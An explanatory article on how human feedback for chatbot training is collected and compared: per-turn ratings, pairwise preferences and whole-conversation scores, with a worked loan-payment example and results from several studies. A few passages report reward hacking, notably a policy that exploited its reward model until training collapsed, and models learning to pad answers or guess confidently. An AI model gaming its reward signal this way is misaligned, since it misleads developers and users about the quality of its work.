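# Collecting human feedback on AI conversations for training: turn ratings, pairwise preferences and whole-dialogue scores

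## The kinds of feedback and how a model learns from them

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. This training makes its writing fluent, but does not teach it to answer questions or to indicate when it lacks an answer. Developers therefore add a stage in which people judge the model's responses and those judgements are used to adjust the model. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the responses are called raters, whether they are paid workers, experts or ordinary users.

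A developer collecting human feedback has to decide what a rater looks at (one reply or a whole conversation) and what kind of answer the rater gives (a score or a choice). These decisions affect how much a judgement costs, how reliable it is and what a model can learn from it.

### The training loop

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they collected feedback at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers, who take small paid jobs online, typed requests of their own choosing to a model and saw two candidate replies at each of its turns. They picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation yielded about four such choices.

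The researchers then used the choices to fit a reward model (their own term is "preference model"). This is a second language model that reads a conversation and a reply and returns a single number, higher for replies that raters would be likelier to prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the common formula that links the numbers to the choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

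R(a) and R(b) are the scores of two replies to the same message. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater prefers reply a is 50%. It rises to 73% if a leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every reply would not change the probabilities. A reward model trained only on choices can therefore rank replies, but its scale has no fixed point at which a reply becomes acceptable.

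Reward models can also learn from ratings. *Poolwise* (2026) used six reward models for its core analysis, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single replies.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy, meaning the model being trained, writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies a little more probable. The reward model stands in for the raters because this stage needs far more judgements than people could supply. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted probabilities matched crowdworkers' choices well on replies like those it had learned from, but that it failed in significant ways once training pushed the policy towards much higher scores. So for about five weeks they gave the crowdworkers newly trained models roughly every week, collected fresh choices and retrained the reward model.

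The 2026 loop follows the same pattern but is more elaborate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the company Reflection. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human labels on 200 to 300 prompts. Five raters per pair scored replies from 1 to 5 on nine attributes, including correctness and tone, and also gave a preference between the reply and a reference reply from another model. Reflection used the mean of the three raters who agreed most as the true label, which discards two opinions on every pair and some of the evidence of how much raters differ.

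The labels were used to tune a reward model. It reads the policy's reply and a reference reply, applies a rubric (a list of criteria written in advance) and returns one of five ratings, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The first version of this method improved the policy for a while and then collapsed, because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. The final version held up better. An automated judge, tuned on the same kind of human labels, predicted that Beam would beat a rival model in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. In this arrangement, people do little of the judging themselves and work mainly on keeping the automatic judges accurate.

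Some methods train on the judgements directly, with no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies and raises the policy's probability of writing the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) applies it to a voice assistant one turn at a time (a turn is a user message and the AI's reply to it). The assistant produced several candidate replies to each message, AI scorers sorted better from worse, and DPO trained the assistant on the resulting pairs. DPO handles human choices in the same way.

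Much of this training works on only one reply at a time, even when the product is a conversation. Reflection cut every conversation in its helpfulness training down to the user's first message. More commonly, the policy writes one reply to a stored history. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that policies trained this way are known to favour the immediate turn at the expense of the whole conversation. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing full dialogues with single prompts to keep the model consistent across exchanges. Training on the result of a whole conversation requires working out which turns made that result better or worse, a problem known as credit assignment.

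### One conversation, judged four ways

Suppose a user asks what it costs per month to borrow 10,000 euros at 6% a year over three years. Reply 1 is a clarifying question. Reply 2 is a confident answer of 327.78 euros. Reply 3 is a monthly budget based on that figure, and reply 4 is a polite closing.

The correct figure is 304.22 euros. With a monthly rate i of 0.5% and 36 equal payments, the payment is 10,000 × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−36). The wrong figure comes from charging 6% on the full 10,000 euros for each of the three years, adding that 1,800 euros of interest to the loan, and dividing the total by 36. A borrower who repays every month owes interest only on the remaining debt, so the interest is about 952 euros. The mistake is plausible, and a reader can't detect it from the wording of reply 2.

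A rater who doesn't notice the error gives the four replies 3, 5, 4 and 5 stars, a mean of 4.25, and gives the whole conversation 5. A rater who calculates the payment gives the replies 3, 1, 2 and 5, a mean of 2.75. The raters agree about the opening question and the goodbye. They disagree about reply 2, the important one, which gets the payment wrong, and reply 3, which relies on that payment. Reply 3 is hard to score on its own because it may be a good budget for someone who does pay 327.78 euros a month. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer interactions, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the general point that the quality of a turn depends on how it shapes later turns as well as on how helpful it is by itself.

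The unit judged and the form of the answer are separate choices, so there are four ways to put this conversation to a rater.

| | Absolute answer | Comparative answer |
|---|---|---|
| **One reply** | Turn-level rating: how many stars does reply 2 deserve? | Pairwise preference between replies: which is better, this reply 2 or another that gives 304.22 euros? |
| **Whole conversation** | Whole-dialogue score: how many stars for all four replies together? | Pairwise preference between conversations: which of two complete loan conversations is better? |

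Absolute scores are usually cardinal feedback, which shows how good something is or how much better it is. A plain choice is ordinal feedback, which shows only which option is better. Comparing two replies can also alert a rater to an error. If one reply gives 327.78 and the other gives 304.22 for the same calculation, the rater knows that they can't both be right, though the rater may still not work out the correct answer. A rater who sees only the first reply gets no such warning.

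### Four real collections

**Comparing replies.** Anthropic's helpful-harmless data come from the loop described above. The base set holds 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred the chosen reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, which discarded most of the information about preference strength. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Like the unsuspecting rater in the loan conversation, workers often missed problems, preferring replies that contained dead web links.

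For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Each participant wrote an opening message, received up to four replies from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants, so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, and at each later turn the participant scored two alternative replies from it. The dataset contains 68,371 scored replies in 8,011 conversations. The conversations average 3.4 turns, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to fine-tune models for individual people.

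Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because scores can be converted into a ranking, but not the reverse, and partly because a score shows how strong a preference is. They acknowledge that placing a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds noise to one person's scores, and that two people's scores are harder to compare than their choices. Participants rated several replies to the same message, so each score was probably partly a comparison with the other replies rather than a purely absolute rating.

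*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors write a message, see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for one. Visitors who can't decide may keep chatting with both models before voting, so a vote can cover several turns. The site, later renamed LMArena, had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and over 3 million by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) came out. Its builders avoided scores because they saw no way to hold so many different people to one grading standard.

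Each vote nominally compares two whole conversations, but in the January 2024 data conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. Since every conversation has at least one turn, roughly seven in ten or more must have ended after a single exchange, so most of those votes compare just two replies. The votes also aren't all preferences, because users can choose "tie" or "both are bad", and "both are bad" judges the quality of the replies rather than comparing them.

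In the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant, users scored whole conversations. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year, 2017. A user who said "let's chat" reached one of the competing bots at random, without learning which, and could stop at any time. The assistant then asked the user to rate the conversation from one to five stars. Many users gave answers like "three and a half", so Amazon changed the system to accept fractions. Teams received the ratings daily, and the ratings helped decide which teams reached the final.

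*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact question as "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" This measures whether people enjoyed the conversation, so a user who got a friendly but wrong answer about a loan could honestly give five stars. Conversations averaged 12 turns, all covered by a single rating. In five user studies, Venkatesh and colleagues also found that people who gave several bots the same score still had a clear order of preference among them, which the ratings didn't capture. Rating was also optional, and *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) notes that only some users did it.

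Of these four, only Anthropic's data was used in the original paper to train a model with the loop above. Chatbot Arena and the Alexa Prize were mainly meant to rank systems, and PRISM to study how people differ. All four show what each kind of judgement looks like when real people give it, but they don't establish which kind trains the better model.

### Noise, bias and agreement

Judgements can contain random noise or systematic bias. Random noise has no consistent direction. The same rater might give a reply 3 stars on Monday and 4 on Thursday, but over many judgements these differences largely cancel. Systematic bias leans one way, so collecting more judgements of the same sort doesn't remove it. Averaging the ratings of a thousand unsuspecting raters would give reply 2 of the loan conversation a precise but wrong score of 5 stars.

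The collected ratings show both noise and systematic differences. The Alexa ratings had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.5 stars, slightly more than the 1.41 that ratings spread evenly over the five values would have. Part of that spread must reflect real differences between bots and between conversations, but much of it could be noise. Amazon also recruited over 2,000 users to rate specifically how engaging their conversations were. Their average was 2.4, against about 3 for Alexa users in general. Either the different question or the different people produced this systematic gap, but we can't tell which from the averages alone.

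Ratings can also become biased over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Existing voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start. The vote log contains no message texts, so Chen and colleagues used difficulty labels and similar controls to test whether harder questions explained the rise, and it remained under all of them. Absolute verdicts from different months therefore reflected different standards, while pairwise comparisons stayed largely consistent.

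Researchers mostly measure how far raters agree with each other (inter-rater agreement) using two statistics that correct for the agreement expected by chance. One of them, Cohen's kappa, applies to two raters who sort items into categories. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of choices, which is a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%.

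Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgements, and on a numerical scale it can count a large gap as worse than a small one. This changes the result for the two loan raters, who match exactly on two replies out of four. Their kappa is 0.38, because kappa treats 5 against 1 as no worse than 5 against 4. Their alpha with squared distances is −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Neither statistic measures whether the ratings are correct, so two raters who both missed the error and both gave 3, 5, 4 and 5 would score a perfect 1 on each.

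## Whether to judge single replies or whole conversations

Raters can catch only the faults visible in the part of the conversation they see. A rater who sees just the loan question and reply 2 can check the payment, but can't tell whether reply 3 will repeat the mistake or whether the user will leave with a workable budget. Raters need to see several replies to catch repetition, contradiction or failure to reach the user's goal.

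Raters usually see the earlier messages when they judge a reply, so they can notice if it contradicts one of them, but they can't see what comes next. A rater may give 3 stars to the clarifying question in reply 1 because it looks like a delay, even if the user's answer makes a correct calculation possible.

Faults that a rater would rarely see when sampling single replies can be common in whole conversations. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each about 30 messages long. Paid readers marked every chatbot reply for specific behaviours, such as ignoring the user. They found contradictions and needless repetition in about 5% of replies. With about 15 chatbot replies per conversation, slightly more than half of all conversations would contain at least one such fault if these faults occurred independently.

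A single score for the whole conversation does not show when things went wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people rated each reply in role-play conversations. The model's replies got worse as the conversation went on, while replies written by people improved slightly. On five of the six qualities rated, including overall quality, the model's average did not differ significantly from the human average, so anyone who had only the averages would have missed the model's decline.

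### Five methods tried on the same chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest direct comparison of judging single replies and judging whole conversations. The study used four versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's AI research group. Crowdworkers played an invented person and chatted with the bots, and each side spoke six times. Smith and colleagues asked the workers which bot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting.

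They collected the answers in five ways:

- After each message, the worker saw one reply from each of two models and chose the better.
- The worker talked to one model and marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or left it unmarked.
- The same worker then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on each question.
- A different worker read two finished conversations, each between a person and a model, and chose the better model.
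- A worker made the same choice between two "self-chats", in which each model had talked to itself.

Smith and colleagues paired a standard model, which had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with three variants. One had no minimum reply length, so it wrote shorter replies. Another had only 90 million parameters. The third had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogue. The table gives the standard model's win rate on the preference question.

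| Method | Against the variant with shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies turn by turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparing whole conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparing whole self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marking single replies from one model | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Scoring one whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

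No method was best in every case. Turn-by-turn comparison separated the models best when one lacked dialogue training. When the models differed in reply length, both kinds of comparison did far better than single-model ratings, probably because a length difference is obvious side by side. Whole-dialogue scores gave the highest win rates against the smaller model on all three questions (60%, 66% and 64%), but only by modest margins over the other methods.

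The percentages are only partly comparable because Smith and colleagues calculated them in different ways. For turn-by-turn comparison, they dropped the opening reply and counted which model won more turns in each conversation. Counting every choice once instead lowers the 93% to 80%. That is still the highest figure in its column, but its lead over whole-conversation comparison shrinks from 23 points to 10. For the single-model methods, they randomly drew ratings of the two models and counted how often the standard model's rating was higher.

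They also treated a higher win rate as a better result because they expected the standard model to be better. That assumption seems safe for the comparison with a model that had no dialogue training, but less safe for the smaller model, since earlier tests had found no significant difference between the two models' self-chats. If those two models were equally good, 49% would be the most accurate figure in the column.

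The gap between 93% and 70% may also come partly from who was judging. The workers who compared replies were taking part in the conversation, while those who compared whole conversations only read them. Smith and colleagues suspect that a senseless reply is more obvious to the person it was meant for. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) compared satisfaction ratings from users and outside readers, with people playing the part of the AI search assistant. The two sets of ratings agreed in part but differed considerably.

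### Hours, drift and mixed methods

Turn-by-turn comparison took an average of 5.73 worker-hours for each pair of models and each question, and whole-conversation comparison took 6.03. The single-model methods took 4.39 hours per model, but that covered all three questions for both single replies and whole conversations. Asking all three questions about one pair of models therefore took about 17 hours with turn-by-turn comparison, 18 with whole-conversation comparison and 9 with single-model ratings. Those are the hours Smith and colleagues spent. They also estimated how long each method would need to show a statistically significant difference. That time roughly followed the win rates, so the fastest method also depended on the pair of models.

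Single-model ratings depended heavily on the day workers gave them, perhaps because different workers were online. Comparisons largely avoid this problem. If one model is rated on Monday and another on Thursday, one may score higher because its raters were more generous. Smith and colleagues dealt with this by collecting ratings for all four models at the same time.

They also measured how stable each method was by cutting the data into blocks of 45 worker-minutes and recalculating the win rate in each. Between blocks, the win rate typically varied by 8 to 11 percentage points for turn-by-turn comparison, 6 to 9 for comparison of self-chats and 14 to 16 for whole-dialogue scores. Counting only the winner of each conversation, as in the 93% figure, made the standard model's lead look larger but raised the variation for turn-by-turn comparison to between 13 and 24 points.

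Since each method had its own strong case, Smith and colleagues tried combining one turn-by-turn judgement with every five comparisons of self-chats. The preference win rates were 80%, 54% and 69%, against 82%, 55% and 66% for self-chats alone, so the mixture recovered very little of the 93%. Mixing worked slightly better for single-model ratings, where the whole-dialogue score had to count five to ten times as much as the marks on replies. That mixture reached a significant result a bit faster than whole-dialogue scores alone and much faster than the marks alone.

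Finch and colleagues got a different ranking of methods. Their readers rated conversations with four chatbots from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, once for every reply and once for the whole conversation, and also compared pairs of conversations. With the same number of conversations for each method, judgments of overall quality separated four of the six pairs of chatbots when readers rated replies, but only one pair when they scored or compared whole conversations. In Smith and colleagues' study, scoring whole conversations beat marking single replies for every pair on the preference question. One likely reason for the difference is that their workers could only mark a reply or leave it unmarked, while Finch and colleagues' readers had five levels.

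Rating replies was also much slower, taking a median of 19.9 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 for whole-dialogue scores and 4.4 for comparisons. Finch and colleagues therefore think whole-dialogue scores may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. They recommend judging individual replies when a developer wants to know what is wrong, because readers who scored whole conversations tended not to distinguish one quality from another.

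### The chosen reply steers the conversation

In turn-by-turn comparison, as in Anthropic's data collection, the conversation continues from the reply that the worker picks. The advantage is that the replies being compared share the same history, so they differ only in what the models wrote. Finch and colleagues left turn-by-turn comparison out of their study because they were working with finished conversations, in which no two replies had the same history.

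The disadvantage is that the conversation never continues from a rejected reply. Suppose a rater sees one reply with an incorrect payment of 327.78 euros and another with the correct payment of 304.22, and picks the second. The conversation continues from the correct figure, and nobody finds out whether the other model would have noticed its mistake or built a budget on it. If the rater picks the first, both models have to write a budget from the wrong payment. The rater may then be choosing between two budgets with the same error, and may prefer the one that handles the wrong number more smoothly.

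Either way, the conversation mixes replies from two models, so a score for the whole conversation wouldn't describe either model. A developer who wants to see how a model handles its own mistakes needs conversations in which that model wrote every reply.

Steering may also affect how results change over the conversation. On the preference question, Smith and colleagues' standard model beat the variant with shorter replies in 40% of comparisons on the first reply and 72% on the sixth. They suggest that opening greetings are hard to judge and that a model's strengths add up over the conversation. But the later histories also contained more of the standard model's chosen replies, which may have been easier for it to continue from. Readers can't separate these explanations using the win rates alone.

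### How turn ratings add up to a final score

Psychologists have good reasons to doubt the simplest assumption, that a conversation's score is the average of its turn ratings. People may give more weight to their early impressions (the primacy effect) or, especially when they judge straight away, to their latest ones (the recency effect).

Smith and colleagues could test this because the same workers marked each reply and then scored the whole conversation. They fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the final score from the six marks:

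final score = b₀ + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₆r₆ + error

Here r₁ is the mark for the first reply, and the weight b₁ is how much the final score changes with that mark when the other five stay the same. The weights tended to be larger for later replies, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a possible recency bias. If workers had simply averaged the six marks, the weights would have been about equal.

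In the loan conversation, the rater who calculated the payment gave the four replies 3, 1, 2 and 5 stars. The first three average 2.0, and the polite closing raises the average to 2.75, although the borrower still has the wrong payment. If the rater's memory favours recent replies, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 (invented for this example), the weighted average is 3.1. With a curt closing that earned only 2 stars, it would be 1.9. The polite closing therefore adds 1.2 stars compared with the curt one, whereas it would add 0.75 under equal weights.

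A heavy weight on the last turn isn't always a mistake, though. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) asked crowdworkers to judge 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more in the overall impression than an earlier one. That is reasonable when the user came for a film and got one at the end. The loan closing is different because it doesn't help with what the user asked for. A regression can't distinguish a sensible emphasis on the outcome from poor memory.

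In Siro and colleagues' study, each worker rated three replies per conversation for relevance and interest, and these ratings together explained 58% of the variation in the overall scores. Four judgements about the whole conversation, such as whether the recommender understood the user, explained 83%, and adding the turn ratings raised this only to 84%. The comparison somewhat favours the whole-conversation judgements, because workers gave them on the same page as the overall score and the turn ratings covered only part of each conversation. Still, 43% of the replies that workers found irrelevant came from conversations with a satisfactory overall rating.

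Amazon's researchers have tried to learn the weights from data. An earlier system, described in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), used the average of the turn ratings as one input for predicting a user's score for the whole conversation. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how an average can fail. A user books a taxi through the voice assistant and then asks to cancel, but the assistant confirms the booking and charges the user's card 50 dollars. The turns score 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, while the whole conversation scores 1.

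Their replacement was a neural network that learned both jobs together from 3,129 Alexa conversations. Trained experts had rated each of the 20,167 turns, and the users had scored the conversations. The network predicted a rating for each turn, gave each turn a weight and combined the weighted ratings with a summary of the full conversation to predict the user's score. Training minimised

L = Lₜ / (2σₜ²) + L_d / (2σ_d²) + log σₜ + log σ_d

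Lₜ is the average squared error on the turn ratings, and L_d is the same for the whole-dialogue scores. The network also learned the two σ values, which represent how noisy each kind of rating is. A noisier kind gets a larger σ and counts for less, and the logarithms keep training from reducing the loss simply by making both σ values huge. The learned variance was 1.2 times as large for users' whole-dialogue scores as for the experts' turn ratings. Some of that extra variance may come from real differences in taste that the network couldn't predict, so it doesn't prove that the users were careless.

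The new model's predictions correlated with users' scores at 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the older approach. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the improvement is uncertain. The learned weights also varied less than the taxi example suggests. In one twelve-turn conversation, they ranged from 0.073 to 0.090, when equal weights would be 0.083. Failed turns got only slightly more weight than successful ones. The network may have picked up other effects of a failure through its summary of the conversation, so the weights may not fully show what mattered.

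In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 6,474 assistant replies from planning tasks such as travel, rated from 1 to 5 by the 90 people who had the conversations. They argue that a session score dilutes the few turns that matter most, but they didn't test this against session scores for the same conversations. They also tested how well an AI judge could predict the turn ratings. Without information about the user, the judge reached a weighted kappa of at most 0.20 (a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones). It reached 0.36 when it was given a summary of the user's past ratings and its scores were adjusted to the user's habits. The judge was a small model, but the difference suggests that even a rating of one reply depends a good deal on who is rating.

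### Telling models apart and training them are different jobs

Smith and colleagues measured sensitivity, meaning how readily a method shows that one model is better than another, but they did not train a model on any of the ratings. A training label has to show which reply should become more likely after a particular conversation history, and a method can rank models well without providing this.

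A method's sensitivity to differences between models seems useful for evaluation, but it could amplify a bias in training. For example, the standard model and its variant with shorter replies differed only in minimum reply length. Side-by-side methods were the most sensitive to this difference because they made it easy to see, and workers generally preferred longer replies. A model trained on those choices could learn to pad its answers.

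Judgements of single replies have a practical advantage for training. Six turn-by-turn choices give six labels, each attached to a particular reply and a shared history, the form the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Developers can also train on choices between whole conversations, but each choice gives only one label and leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved.

Turn labels can teach a model to favour replies that look good at the time but lead to worse conversations. If raters give a clarifying question 3 stars and a confident guess 5, training will favour guessing, even when conversations that begin with a question end better. Smith and colleagues asked workers to choose the reply they would prefer "in a long conversation", which encourages them to think ahead, but they still have to guess how the conversation will go.

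The chatbots in this comparison were also far weaker than those of 2026. The 93% came from a model whose replies often made little sense in context, and developers now rarely have to compare a reply like that with a sensible one. The smaller model may be a closer parallel to today's comparisons, and turn-by-turn choices did worst in that case. This parallel is a guess, because none of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here repeats the five-way test on current models.

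### Conditions that favour each unit

Judging single replies works better when a rater can spot the fault immediately, as with a wrong calculation or an ignored instruction, and when the developer needs many labels tied to particular replies. Comparing two replies to the same conversation history also protects against raters being stricter on some days than others. If the fault lies in one sentence of a long reply, a rater can mark that sentence instead. Raters should always see the earlier messages, because otherwise they can't recognise when a reply contradicts them.

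Judging whole conversations is better when success depends on several turns, when the likely faults are repetition or inconsistency, or when the developer mainly wants a cheap overall score. However, raters can have trouble choosing between two whole conversations. For *Mem-PAL* (2025), a study of assistants that remember their users, two students compared 80 pairs of conversations and called more pairs ties than an AI judge did. A developer planning to train on such comparisons should expect some ties.

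When the user has several definite goals, it makes sense to judge each goal separately, as a unit between the single reply and the whole conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, has AI judges decide whether the assistant fully met each of the user's requests, and also score the whole dialogue. In the loan conversation, this would give one verdict on the payment and another on the budget, and a polite goodbye couldn't change either. The separate verdicts matter because correctness makes up only 30% of the whole-dialogue score, so a conversation with a wrong answer could still get 0.70 out of 1 if everything else were perfect. Human raters could do the same, saying whether the user got what they came for before giving their overall impression.

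## Whether to ask for a star rating or a comparison

Raters use star scales differently. One saves five stars for replies that couldn't be improved, and another gives five to anything without an obvious fault, so the same score can express different opinions. In a comparison, each rater applies the same standard to both replies, so differences between raters' standards largely cancel out. Comparisons also pick up differences too small for a star scale. If two replies give the correct loan payment but only one shows the calculation, a rater may give both five stars and still prefer the one with the calculation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) that raters had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

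A plain comparison doesn't show whether the winning reply is good. If two replies both get the payment wrong, one giving 327.78 euros and the other 350, a rater can pick the first because it is closer to the correct amount. The label is then the same as for a choice between two excellent replies. Ratings of two stars and one star would show that both failed. Developers can also collect a rating when there is only one reply, as is usual in a finished product.

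### How comparisons became the usual choice

The practice of asking for comparisons owes much to work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, each clip one to two seconds long. Raters picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating a clip's score as the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment in it. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for mistakes people make even when the difference is large. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

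The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They reported this from experience, without measurements. They also ran an experiment in which a program that knew the true reward for each clip replaced the human raters, supplying either the exact totals or just the winner of each pair. On the robot tasks, learning from winners worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither form was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore be easier to learn from even when the scores contain no errors, but the experiment didn't test how noisy human scores are.

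Christiano and colleagues also varied the length of the clips. Longer clips helped train the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which rating time was roughly proportional to length. Raters of conversations also need time at the start, since they have to read the history before judging even a one-line reply. But a two-second clip is too unlike a conversation for this result to settle how much of a conversation raters should judge.

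Comparisons are still the default. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and natural fit with probability models of choice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) repeats the claim that preferences are "often far easier" for people to give than calibrated scores, but uses it as motivation and doesn't test it.

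### Ratings and rankings of the same replies

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the higher-rated of two replies also wins a direct comparison, as it should if ratings and comparisons capture the same opinion. The test used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw the replies in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The paper combined three workers' answers for each item, converted the ratings into wins and ties, and reported that the two methods disagreed on 58% of pairs. However, its table of the human answers gives 59.4%. The 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5, an AI model that judged replies in the same two ways, so the text seems to have swapped the two figures.

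| | Ranked equal | First ranked better | Second ranked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **First rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Second rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most of these disagreements (45% of pairs), one form produced a tie and the other a winner, which could simply mean that the replies were close. The ratings favoured one reply and the ranking the other in only 14.2% of pairs. When both forms produced a winner, it was the same reply 66% of the time.

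Ties don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Given how often each form produced ties and wins, the two would agree on about 33% of pairs by chance. They agreed on 41%, which gives a kappa of only 0.11.

Raters disagree even when they all answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's ranking with the combined ranking of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and rankings in the table agree at about 63%. So switching between ratings and rankings changed the answers little more than switching raters did. The switch probably had some effect of its own, because combined answers from three workers should be steadier than one worker's answer, and two panels ranking the same pairs would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time.

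The replies also made disagreement between ratings and rankings likely. Both replies in each pair came from the same model, they averaged just under 50 words, and about 80% of all replies scored above the midpoint of the scale. When one reply was rated higher but the other was ranked higher, the two ratings were closer together than in pairs where the ratings and ranking agreed. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings for both replies side by side, and these disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of ratings used the same 7-point scale, so the scale can't explain that disagreement, which leaves ordinary noise and the effect of seeing the two replies together.

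Ratings and comparisons match far better when the same people give both. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters saw two replies, scored each one and then said which they preferred. The gap in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. But the raters may have wanted to stay consistent with the scores they had just given. Wang and colleagues had also averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs with widely scattered answers. The true effect of asking for a rating or a comparison probably lies between this result and Bansal and colleagues' 58%, which came from different people judging similar replies separately.

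Bansal and colleagues suspect that people look for different qualities when they rate replies than when they compare them. In their summary, workers rated denser replies higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In one of their examples, however, the workers who ranked the replies preferred the denser one, while those who rated them marked it down. It is therefore unclear which qualities matter more in each format.

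The format also changed how much a model seemed to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, using GPT-3.5's judgements because they had too few human ones. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies, and people judged the picks against replies from a stronger model. When people ranked the replies, training on rankings raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated them, the gains were 4.3 points from rankings and 5.0 from ratings. Each reward model did better than the other when people judged in the format it was trained on, but the 0.7-point gap under ratings is too small to mean much on 553 instructions. The fall from 11.2 to 4.3 is more worrying, because a developer who trains and tests only with rankings could see more than twice the improvement that ratings would show.

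### What a list of wins leaves out

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the gaps between scores for replies to the same message, so its zero point can differ from one message to the next. If we raised every score for the loan question by ten and lowered every score for a medical question by ten, the scores would fit the raters' choices equally well, because nobody compared a loan reply with a medical one. So we can't tell from the choices alone whether the loan reply was better than the medical reply.

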